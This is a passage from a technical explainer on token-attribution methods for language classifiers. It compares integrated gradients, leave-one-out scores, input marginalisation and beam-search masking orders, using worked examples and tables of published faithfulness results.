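| Derivative for "film" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Input times gradient uses only the last column. Integrated gradients averages over the whole path, which gives 1.5 for "great", 1.5 for "superb", −2 for "slow" and 0.5 for "film". These scores produce the better masking order.

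They also add up to 1.5, which is the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

Σ<sub>i,v</sub> IG<sub>i,v</sub> = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof uses the chain rule. Along the path, f changes at a rate equal to the sum of all its derivatives, each multiplied by (x<sub>i,v</sub> − x′<sub>i,v</sub>), the rate at which the corresponding entry changes. Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the total change in f equals the sum of the scores.

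Completeness gives the scores a unit, so a score of −2 for "slow" means that the method assigns the word a 2-point decrease as its part of the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as the basis for interpreting both the size and the sign of a score. Completeness also rules out the single-input failure above, because the only input that differs must receive the whole change.

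Completeness does not guarantee that the method divides the total correctly. Giving each of the four words 0.375 would also satisfy it, as would giving "great" 3 points and "superb" none. The second division results from a different path, where "great" goes from 0 to 1 before "superb" starts to move. Sundararajan and colleagues show that completeness holds for every path that moves each input from its reference value to its actual value without reversing direction. They choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

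Methods that average over several paths can also treat interchangeable inputs equally, but their scores can differ from those of integrated gradients. For the function min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) at x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 3, with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives the whole output to x<sub>1</sub> because x<sub>1</sub> is the smaller value along the path. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

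Madsen and colleagues suggest a variant of integrated gradients that skips the multiplication by the input. It would average the full table along the path and could then take the norm of each row. In the invented model, every row would average to 1.5, 1.5, −2 and 0.5, with an L2 norm of 2.96, so the four-way tie would return. The variant avoids saturation but again measures sensitivity at a position, so it should be judged as a different kind of score.

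### Steps and cost

Software cannot usually compute the integral exactly, so it adds up derivatives at m points along the path:

IG<sub>i,v</sub> ≈ (x<sub>i,v</sub> − x′<sub>i,v</sub>) × 1/m × Σ<sub>k=1</sub><sup>m</sup> ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i,v</sub>

This version takes each derivative at the end of its step, so it includes the saturated point at α = 1 but not the steep one at α = 0. Madsen and colleagues use it with 20 steps. In the invented model, 20 steps give an average derivative for "great" of 3 × (1 − 0.525) = 1.425 instead of 1.5. With a single step, the average is 0 and the method reduces to input times gradient. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) treats the gradient method as this special case of integrated gradients, with one step and a reference of zeros.

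| Score | "great" | "superb" | "slow" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.425 | 1.425 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

The total with 20 steps is 0.15 too low, an error of 10%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and advise users to compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if they do not match. The invented model needs 40 steps to reach 5%. Taking the derivative at the midpoint of each step would give the exact answer here even with one step, because the derivative falls in a straight line. The error doesn't change the ranking in this example, but it could reorder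 tokens whose scores are close.

More strongly nonlinear models need more steps. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000.

The gradient norm and input times gradient each need one forward and one backward pass per text. Integrated gradients with m steps needs m of each. The number of passes does not depend on the number of tokens, although each pass takes longer for a longer text. With re-scoring in steps of 10%, the masking test needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes per text for either of the first two scores, and 200 of each for integrated gradients with 20 steps. Processing several points of the path at once saves time but does not reduce the amount of computation.

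### One-hot space and embedding space

All the formulas so far use derivatives with respect to the one-hot vectors x<sub>i</sub>. Many programs compute them with respect to the embeddings e<sub>i</sub> instead, so each token has d derivatives, written g<sub>i</sub>, and not V. The two sets are linked by e<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>E. By the chain rule, the derivative for word v at position i is the dot product of that word's embedding with g<sub>i</sub>, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries:

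∂f/∂x<sub>i,v</sub> = E<sub>v</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>

For the token that is present, E<sub>v</sub> is e<sub>i</sub>, so input times gradient is the same number in both spaces:

Σ<sub>v</sub> x<sub>i,v</sub> × ∂f/∂x<sub>i,v</sub> = e<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>

Using dot products saves memory. A text of 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 25 million one-hot derivatives, but the dot products require only the embeddings and their derivatives.

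The gradient norm depends on the space in which the gradient is taken. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three words with the embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the embedding derivatives at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 2).

| Position | Embedding derivatives | L2 norm, embedding space | One-hot derivatives | L2 norm, one-hot space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 |
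| Second | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The second position ranks higher by the embedding norm and lower by the one-hot norm. The model is very sensitive to the second embedding dimension at that position, but no word in the vocabulary has a large value in that dimension. The embedding norm includes this sensitivity even though changing the word could hardly change that dimension. The one-hot norm weights each direction by the embeddings in the vocabulary, so this dimension adds little to it. Two papers that report a "gradient norm" may therefore rank the same tokens differently for the same model.

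Integrated gradients gives the same token scores in one-hot and embedding space if the reference inputs correspond and the software sums the entries for each token. A one-hot row of zeros corresponds to an embedding of zeros. If the reference is the placeholder instead, its one-hot row has a 1 in the placeholder's column, so the factor (x<sub>i,v</sub> − x′<sub>i,v</sub>) is 1 for the actual token and −1 for the placeholder. The score has to include both entries, and software that keeps only the actual token's entry would break completeness.

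It is also easy to lose the sign of a token's score by accident when combining values across embedding dimensions. Suppose a token's embedding has two dimensions, with integrated gradients of 2 and −1.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the token has almost no net effect. The sum of their absolute values is 3.9, which may put the token at the top of the ranking. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering language models, sums absolute values in this way after computing integrated gradients on a model's internal representations with 50 steps. The resulting absolute score no longer satisfies completeness. It also differs from the absolute value of the sum, which is 0.1 in this example.

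### Choosing a reference input and a path

Integrated gradients explains only the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the reference input. If a classifier gives the text a probability of 0.95 and the reference input a probability of 0.90, the token scores add up to only 0.05. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a reference input with an output near zero. They add that it should also carry no signal. For example, someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that picture were the reference input, the explanation would partly reflect the altered picture.

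A black image meets both conditions for many image classifiers, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word, though they admit that a text of zeros is not a valid input. For the translation system, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

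Zeros remain a common choice. Madsen and colleagues used them in 2024, and so did *DBR* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four reference inputs for RoBERTa:

- zeros
- the embedding of the masking placeholder
- the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused positions
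- the average of all input embeddings

It warns that scores are reliable only if the choice is appropriate. Some studies leave the choice to their software. For instance, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the Captum library's default.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (Guide Labs, 2026) raise a stronger objection to zeros, which is that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Their own model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has a placeholder that does represent missing information, and they use its embedding as the reference input. They describe the whole path from the placeholder to the actual token as familiar to the model. But masking during training covers only the two ends of that path, because each token is either masked or not. The mixtures in between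 correspond to no training text.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also criticizes the path. It compares its own gradient score for language models with a version averaged along a straight line from zeros, which takes about 20 times the computation, and concludes that the unfamiliar part of the path distorts the scores. *GrAInS* (2025), which selects influential tokens to steer models, found integrated gradients more reliable than either plain gradients or an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input, both on language models and on models that also process images. The two findings are compatible because the papers compare different methods, and integrated gradients may improve on plain gradients even if the path distorts its scores.

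Completeness cannot show which reference input to choose, because the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) for every reference input x′ and every suitable path. The check recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues therefore detects too few steps but not an unsuitable reference. The choice has to be based on how the model was trained or on a separate test of the resulting scores.

One response is to replace the straight line with a nonlinear path, as one version in the 2025 study of RoBERTa does, because points on a straight line between embeddings do not represent real text. Another is to move one token at a time and keep the others fixed. Ancona and colleagues show that averaging a token's derivative along such a path, and multiplying by the input, gives exactly the fall in the output when that token alone is removed. In the invented model, this gives 0, 0, −2 and 0.5, the same as input times gradient,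 because f is linear in each word when the others are fixed. These scores can be calculated without derivatives, from the outputs at the two ends of each path.

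## Computing leave-one-out scores

A leave-one-out (LOO) score is the fall in the output after masking one token and leaving all the others in place:

LOO<sub>i</sub> = f(x) − f(x with token i masked)

In the invented model, the LOO scores are 0 for "great", 0 for "superb", −2 for "slow" and 0.5 for "film". A positive score means the token supports the class. The absolute version drops the signs.

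LOO takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each of its T tokens. It needs no backward passes, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret, as long as the model returns a number for the class. But the number of passes grows with the length of the text, which is not true of gradient scores. In a masking test that re-scores the tokens in steps of 10%, masked tokens need no new score, so the ten rounds take about 5.5T passes in total, or 110 for a 20-token sentence and about 2,800 for a 512-token record. Integrated gradients with 20 steps takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes for either text over the same ten rounds.

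### The output being compared

Madsen and colleagues take LOO from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, which measured the output in a less common way. With S as the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, the reported scores correspond to

(S without the word − S) / S

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two terms in the numerator, which would reverse the signs of its results. Dividing by S makes the scores depend heavily on the model's confidence. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score of 9.5, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.51 gives 0.32. The scale is also lopsided, since no word can score below −1 but "masterpiece" averaged 104 in one of the sentiment classifiers.

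Li and colleagues used the negative scores to find words that mislead a model. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, so the classifier did much better without it.

Later work usually takes a plain difference of logits, probabilities or log odds. In the invented model, masking "slow" changes the logit four times as much as masking "film" (2 against 0.5). It changes the probability less than twice as much (0.15 against 0.09), because the probability is already close to 1 and cannot rise much further. With two classes, converting logits to probabilities never changes the order of a text's signed scores, but it can change the order of the absolute scores.

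### What replaces the token

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove a feature, which model output they examine, and how they summarise the feature's influence. LOO specifies only the third choice. The removal method matters especially for text, because a language model has no built-in way to represent a word as absent, and each way of imitating absence gives the score a different meaning.

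| Replacement | What the score compares the text with |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | A shorter text in which the neighbouring words have closed up |
| Mask token | A text of the same length with a placeholder in one position |
| Unknown-word token | A text with an unrecognised word in that position |
| Zero embedding | A text with an empty vector in that position |
| Plausible words, averaged | The texts that somebody might have written instead |

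Deleting a word can change more than that word's contribution. Removing "not" from "not bad" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning and moves every later word up one position. Replacing the word with the mask token avoids both effects, but only if the model has learned to treat that token as missing information. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask token out of their comparison because their classifiers had never seen it during training on the task.

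The unknown-word token normally stands for a word outside the vocabulary, so a text may already contain one before any word is replaced. Ancona and colleagues point out that any replacement that is also a valid input creates this ambiguity, since the model receives the same input whether a feature is missing or actually has that value.

"Zero" can refer to two procedures. Li and colleagues set the word's vector to zeros. Kim and colleagues replace the word with token 0 from BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token, and its embedding need not be all zeros.

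### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues object to all fixed replacements because a classifier tends to be less confident about unfamiliar text, which can make an unimportant token look important. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with padding lowers the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look like evidence of positive sentiment.

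Their alternative, input marginalisation, asks BERT which words could fill the gap. It runs the classifier on each candidate and averages the outputs, weighted by the probability q<sub>v</sub> that BERT gives to candidate v:

average output = Σ<sub>v</sub> q<sub>v</sub> × f(x with v at position i)

The score is the difference between the log odds of the original output and the log odds of this average. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

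Averaging over BERT's full vocabulary takes 30,522 classifier passes per token. Kim and colleagues found that ignoring candidates with a probability of 0.00001 or less reduced this to 791 on average and left the scores almost unchanged (correlation 0.9999). A 20-token sentence still needs nearly 16,000 passes, compared with 20 for ordinary LOO.

The average has a flaw that more computation cannot remove, because the original word is itself one of the candidates. If BERT gives it probability q, then the difference between the original output and the average is

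(1 − q) × [f(x) − average output over the other candidates]

When f is a probability, this difference cannot exceed 1 − q. In the invented model, suppose BERT gave "film" a probability of 90% and none of the other candidates affected f. The difference for "film" would then be 0.05 instead of 0.5, even though the model uses the word exactly as before.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, demonstrate this with the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word scores close to zero even after they randomise the classifier's final layer. BERT guessed the missing word correctly about half the time on film reviews and more often on two other datasets, so the problem is common. A near-zero score correctly shows that the word adds little to what its context implies, but it would mislead a reader who wants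 to know which words the classifier uses.

### The test's own replacement favours a matching score

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalisation beat padding and the unknown-word token in a masking test on 700 film-review sentences. Their test replaced the top-ranked words with words sampled from BERT. Pham and colleagues suspected that this favoured a score also based on BERT, and ran two versions of the test on BERT classifiers, one that deleted the top-ranked words and one that replaced them with BERT's first suggestion. Both versions stopped at 20% of the words. The results are areas under the class-probability curve, so lower is better. The e-SNLI dataset is a version of SNLI in which people have marked the important words.

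| Dataset and test | Padding | Unknown-word token | Deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, words deleted | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** | 0.473 |
| SST2, words replaced by BERT | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 | **0.492** |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 | **0.282** |

In all four rows, the score that performs best is the one that removes words the same way the test does. On SST2, changing the test swaps the best and worst methods.

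Pham and colleagues then compared deletion and input marginalisation in the variant of the test that trains new models on the altered texts. Deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. The one significant result is weak evidence for deletion because it came at a 10% masking level in a version of the test that deleted words. Still, these results don't justify the much greater computation that input marginalisation requires.

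A masking test that uses the mask token tends to favour leave-one-out scores computed with the same token. This is acceptable if the user takes removing a word to mean masking it, but the result may not hold for other kinds of removal.

### Redundant words

No choice of replacement solves LOO's main problem, which is redundancy. "Great" and "superb" both score zero, so LOO ranks them below "film".

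Re-scoring helps only after one of the duplicates has gone. Here are the scores as the test masks the highest-scoring word each time, choosing "great" at random when it ties with "superb":

| Already masked | "great" | "superb" | "slow" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| "film" | 0 | 0 | −2 | – |
| "film", "great" | – | 3 | −2 | – |
| "film", "great", "superb" | – | – | −2 | – |

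"Superb" jumps to 3 at the third step, but LOO gives no reason to mask "great" in the first place. In a longer text, the test would first go through every word with a small positive score. LOO gives the same order as signed input times gradient, so its RACU is also 86%.

In real classifiers, too, a single word seldom determines the prediction. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with texts of about 300 tokens. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Redundancy is one likely reason that deleting a single token has so little effect, but many words are also unimportant.

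LOO makes the opposite error when a prediction requires both of two words. If f = 3ab, masking either word lowers the output from 3 to 0, so each word scores 3 and the total is twice the output.

Ancona and colleagues prove that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Their test is whether the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing all n together. LOO always passes for n = 1, and integrated gradients passes when n is the total number of features. No method that gives each feature one number can pass for every n unless the model is linear.

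In Ancona and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews, LOO scores matched the effect of removing n features less well as n grew. For one image of a handwritten digit, removing LOO's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels. They therefore recommend LOO for finding the few most important features and integrated gradients for effects that involve many features together.

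Masking pairs of words as well would catch two words that can replace each other, but would still miss three that can all replace one another. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 190 in a 20-token sentence to 130,816 in a 512-token text. A search over masking orders avoids testing every combination.

### When leave-one-out equals input times gradient

LOO and input times gradient give the same four scores in the invented model because its output is linear in each token when the others are fixed, and because masking a token is the same as replacing its vector with zeros.

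LOO and input times gradient can give different scores because LOO measures the actual fall in f when a token is removed, while input times gradient extrapolates from the rate of change at the full text.

The single-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) breaks the first condition. At x = 2, input times gradient gives a score of 0, while LOO gives the correct effect, f(2) − f(0) = 1. LOO therefore solves saturation when one input has passed the level beyond which increasing it changes nothing, but not when several inputs can replace one another.

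Language models break the first condition throughout. For example, RoBERTa adds position information to each token's embedding and immediately rescales the result to a standard size. Without the position information, halving an embedding would leave the rescaled vector unchanged, so input times gradient would be zero for every token, however much the model relied on that token.

The second condition fails whenever the replacement has a nonzero embedding. Let e be the token's embedding, m the mask token's and g the derivatives. Masking replaces e with m, so the gradient estimate of the drop in output is (e − m) · g, whereas input times gradient gives e · g. If e · g is 0.5 and m · g is 0.3, the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.5, even if the model is linear. Deletion is even further from any gradient estimate, because it also shifts the positions of the words that follow.

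### Two metrics that leave-one-out wins by construction

Some published tests of faithfulness remove only one token at a time. Zhou and Shah discuss two of them:

- **Decision flip** is the share of texts in which removing the top-ranked token changes the predicted class.
- **Deletion rank correlation** removes each token separately, records the fall in the output, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the scores.

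Their Theorem 1 states that LOO achieves the best possible value on both metrics. For the second metric, if the score and the metric use the same output and the same kind of removal, the falls in output are the LOO scores, so the correlation is 1.

For decision flip, the proof shows only that the token whose removal lowers f most is the "most likely" to change the decision. With two classes and f as a probability, the result is exact, because if any single removal takes the probability below one half, the removal with the largest fall does too. With three classes it can fail. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one token gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which leaves the first class ahead. Removing another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which changes the decision, but LOO would rank this token lower because the first class's probability falls less.

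Zhou and Shah tested several methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews. LIME and SHAP both measure a word's influence across many partial versions of the text. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, while SHAP averages the word's effect.

| Method | Decision flip | Deletion rank correlation | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 26.4% | 1.000 | 0.509 |
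| LIME | 25.5% | 0.527 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 0.369 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 0.369 | 0.525 |
| Gradient norm | 10.5% | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| Random | 3.4% | 0.004 | 0.218 |

LOO necessarily comes first on the two single-token metrics, but it comes fourth on comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing more and more words. Because the task has two classes, LOO's decision-flip rate of 26.4% is the highest any ranking could reach. In nearly three quarters of the reviews, no single deletion changes the predicted class, so every ranking scores the same on them.

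The deletion rank correlation measures agreement with LOO. Some earlier studies explicitly compared attention weights and gradients with LOO, and Madsen and colleagues object that such comparisons assume the LOO scores are faithful. The same objection applies to the deletion rank correlation. In the invented model, integrated gradients has a deletion rank correlation of only 0.33 because it ranks "great" and "superb" above "film", and this ranking is also why it does better in the masking test.

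A comparison that relies on either metric therefore cannot show that LOO is the most faithful method. The metrics are still useful for finding out what happens when a single word is removed, but LOO measures that directly. Zhou and Shah suggest that decision flip may be too restrictive for texts with redundant words, and comparisons that include LOO need a test that removes several tokens together. Even then, LOO keeps a small advantage if the test removes tokens one at a time in the same way, because its first choice always produces the largest possible first drop.

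## Searching for the best masking order

A masking test needs only a ranking of the tokens and the model's outputs, so Zhou and Shah noticed that it can be used to produce explanations as well as evaluate them. Software can search directly for the ranking that does best on the test. They argue that if comprehensiveness (the average fall in the output as the top-ranked tokens are masked) measures the quality of an explanation, there is no reason to settle for a ranking that scores below the maximum. The beam-search score, or Beam, is the ranking that such a search finds.

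### Explanations that solve a metric

Let m(x, e) be the value of a metric for a text x and an explanation e, which is a list of T numbers. Higher values are better, so sufficiency gets a minus sign. In Zhou and Shah's terms, an explanation e* solves the metric if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

LOO has such a guarantee for the deletion rank correlation. No simple formula is known for comprehensiveness, and there are infinitely many lists of T numbers to try, but two properties of the metric make a search possible.

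First, only the ranking matters. Two explanations that put the tokens in the same order get the same value, even if their scores differ. A sentence of T tokens therefore has T! orders to consider, which is 24 for the four-word example and about 10<sup>17</sup> for a sentence of 19 words.

The second is that the metric is a sum over steps, and the term for step k depends only on the top k tokens:

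m(x, e) = Σ h(x, top k tokens of e), summed from k = 0 to T

For comprehensiveness, h is the drop in the output after removing the top k tokens, divided by T + 1. An unfinished ranking therefore already has a partial total, so the search can discard a poor start without trying every way to complete it. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines the importance of image regions by a sum of the same form. Its target order maximises the sum of the scores for the first region, the first two regions together, and so on.

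Zhou and Shah rule out an exhaustive search at 19 words. They are right if the software tries every order, but it doesn't have to, because the fall at each step depends only on which words are missing, not the order in which they were removed. The software only needs to store the best order leading to each set of missing words. A 19-word sentence has 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, such sets, so finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation at 19 words and is infeasible at 40.

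Under the conditions that make comprehensiveness and ACU rank orders identically, the order that maximises comprehensiveness also maximises ACU and RACU.

### The algorithm

Beam search builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the best B unfinished ones. B is called the beam width. For comprehensiveness, Zhou and Shah's algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a single empty order.
2. Extend each order in the beam by every token that it does not yet contain, making a separate copy for each.
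3. For each copy, mask all its tokens, record how far the output has fallen from f(x), and add this to the copy's running total.
4. Keep the B copies with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the orders contain all T tokens.
6. Take the order with the highest total. Give its first token the value T, its second T − 1, and so on down to 1.
7. Shift all the values by the same amount, so that tokens that count against the class can get negative ones.

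Step 7 does not change the ranking. Zhou and Shah delete words where step 3 masks them, but the search is otherwise the same.

With B = 1, the search is LOO with re-scoring after every token. The beam holds only one order, so all its extensions start from the same total, and the search picks the token whose masking lowers the output most at that point. In the invented model, it returns the order seen earlier, "film", "great", "superb", "slow", with a comprehensiveness of 1.2.

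With B = 2, "great" stays in the beam after the first step because it is the second-best candidate. The table shows the orders in the beam after each step, with ties broken in favour of "great".

| Step | Best order | Total | Second order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | 0.5 | great | 0 |
| 2 | great, superb | 3.0 | film, great | 1.0 |
| 3 | great, superb, film | 6.5 | film, great, superb | 4.5 |
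| 4 | great, superb, film, slow | 8.0 | film, great, superb, slow | 6.0 |

The order that starts with "great" overtakes the other at the second step, when masking "superb" brings f down to −1.5. Its full curve is 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2, 0, which gives a comprehensiveness of 8 / 5 = 1.6. Trying all 24 orders confirms that none scores higher.

The resulting values are 4 for "great", 3 for "superb", 2 for "film" and 1 for "slow" before the shift. These values are only ranks. "Superb" could just as well have come first, and the equal spacing does not show that "great" and "superb" together are worth six times as much as "film". Zhou and Shah accept this as a limitation, but argue that researchers have barely studied what the sizes of scores add to the ranking, and that many explanation tools show only the top few tokens.

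### Why the beam may have to be wide

Width 2 is enough here only because just one word, "film", ranks above "great" at the first step. Suppose the text also contained "plot", with the same weight of 0.5. The first step would then keep "film" and "plot" and discard "great". The second step would keep the same pair of words twice, as "film, plot" and "plot, film". The search would end with a comprehensiveness of 1.42, while the best order reaches 2.08. Width 3 finds that order, and each additional word like "plot" requires increasing the width by one. Discarding duplicate orders of the same words would free some places at no loss, since duplicates have identical continuations.

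Some narrow searches have a theoretical guarantee, but it does not apply to this case. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, restates the classical guarantee for greedy selection, which is beam search with B = 1. If adding elements never lowers the objective, and an element never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one contained in it (a property called submodularity), greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value that any set of the same size could achieve.

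Masking redundant words breaks the second condition. Masking "superb" doesn't change the output at first, but lowers it by 3 points once "great" is masked. Masking "slow" raises the output, which breaks the first condition. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* acknowledges that interactions in real networks can also violate the assumptions, and claims only that greedy search remains effective in practice.

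### What the search costs

At step k, each order in the beam has T − k + 1 tokens left to try. Adding up the steps gives a limit on the number of forward passes:

B × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = B·T(T + 1)/2

With B = 10, the limit is 1,900 passes for a sentence of 19 tokens and 451,500 for a text of 300. LOO without re-scoring takes 20 and 301. Beam needs fewer passes than this limit, because the first step starts from one empty order and different orders often lead to the same masked text. In the worked example with B = 2, the limit is 20 passes, but the search produces only 13 different masked texts. The number of passes still grows with the square of the text's length.

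Madsen and colleagues measured how long each score took to compute on a single V100 graphics card. They ran Beam with B = 10, optimizing for comprehensiveness. The times below are for the smaller of their two RoBERTa models on the test sets of bAbI-2 (1,000 texts from an artificial question-answering task) and SST2 (872 much shorter sentences).

| Score | bAbI-2 | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 min | 2 min |
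| Integrated gradients | 10 min | 4 min |
| LOO | 39 min | 9 min |
| Beam | 20 h 56 min | 18 min |

Beam takes twice as long as LOO on SST2 and 32 times as long on bAbI-2. Four of the sixteen datasets had texts too long for Beam: IMDB film reviews, bAbI-3, and two sets of hospital records.

Madsen and colleagues recomputed the other scores as the masking proceeded but ran Beam only once per text, since each step of the search already takes the earlier masks into account. This makes the comparison fairer to Beam than it looks. They say that running Beam again on the partly masked text would give exactly the same results. That is true for B = 1 and, apart from ties, for a perfect search, because the end of the best order is also the best order for the remaining words. At widths in between, a new search could use all B places to continue a single order, and might find a better ending than the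 first search did.

Researchers who explain image classifiers have also tried to reduce the quadratic number of passes this search requires. *PhaseWin* (2026) discards regions that look unpromising and closely examines only a small group, so it doesn't test every remaining region at every step. *Less is More* (2025) builds the order from both ends at once, using the weakest candidates from the forward search to fill the last places. It also notes that most known shortcuts for greedy search help little here because they find a good set of elements but not a good order. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) questions whether users need the whole order. Its method looks for the best set of a fixed size and completes the ranking only when a test requires it. Similarly, a user who reads only the five darkest words of a heat map could save many passes by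 stopping the search after five steps, which takes at most B × 5T passes.

### Results on the metric it optimises

Zhou and Shah ran the search with B = 100 on the same film-review classifier as the other methods, using sentences that averaged 19 words. They optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency so that one search would serve both measures.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
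|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| LOO | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

A search that optimises a metric should score best on it, and optimising a metric may make it a worse measure of quality, so the table is more informative about the other methods. On this model, LIME achieves 89% of the search's improvement in comprehensiveness over random order, a single round of LOO achieves 56%, and the gradient norm achieves 21%. LIME therefore comes close to the best score the search found.

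Beam search came first on both measures, and Zhou and Shah infer from this that one explanation can be optimal for both. This is not always true, because when words are redundant, the best order on one measure may not be the best on the other, as in the invented model.

Widening the beam improved comprehensiveness only slightly. With B = 1, the search reached 0.717 in 0.38 seconds per explanation. With B = 100, it reached 0.740 in 4.37 seconds, and most of that improvement came within the first ten places. The narrowest search beat LIME in less than a tenth of LIME's 4.75 seconds, and had 90% of the full search's advantage over LOO.

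The benefit depends on the search target as well as on re-scoring. A target that combines comprehensiveness with sufficiency also rewards a word that supports the class by itself. In the invented model, keeping only "great" gives an output of 3, so a search on the combined target picks "great" first even with B = 1. It then finds the order that a search on comprehensiveness alone needs B = 2 to find. Madsen and colleagues used comprehensiveness alone, so their version of Beam doesn't have this advantage. They note that LOO occasionally does better than Beam in their masking test, and attribute this to the limited width of the search. Another possible cause is that the test measures performance in 10% steps, so it doesn't measure quite the same quantity that Beam maximises.

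### A kind of masking or a family of its own

Madsen and colleagues class Beam as a masking method and describe it as a recursive version of leave-one-out (LOO). Like LOO, it needs no gradients and depends on how the model responds to the placeholder.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* distinguishes "salience methods", such as LIME and integrated gradients, which give every token a number, from "search methods", which go through possible sets of tokens and return the set that does best on the metric. Beam combines the two, because it searches but returns a ranking.

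The search methods in that study can choose a new set of tokens at each size, while a ranking has to keep every token it has already chosen. In the invented model, the best single word to mask is "film", the best pair is "great" and "superb", and the best three are all of these words. The falls are 0.5, 3 and 3.5, and 1.5 for the whole text, so the average over the five steps is 1.7. No ranking can exceed 1.6, because none can start with "film" and then drop it. Published results for the two kinds of search therefore can't be compared directly.

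The study also shows that searching is no guarantee of success. It gave each method about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation and included random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. On BoolQ, where a BERT model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, the methods achieved these average falls in probability:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, in percentage points |
|---|---|
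| Parallel local search | 72.8 |
| Random search | 55.8 |
| LIME | 52.0 |
| Anchors | 29.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 |

Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries a similar set, moving to it only if the metric improves. It was the only method to beat random search consistently across the datasets. Anchors also uses beam search, but it does worse on comprehensiveness because it looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction when other words change, not for words that make the output fall. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A new explanation method that beats a random order may therefore still do worse than the best of a thousand random guesses, so a fair comparison should include both baselines.

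### The search as a yardstick

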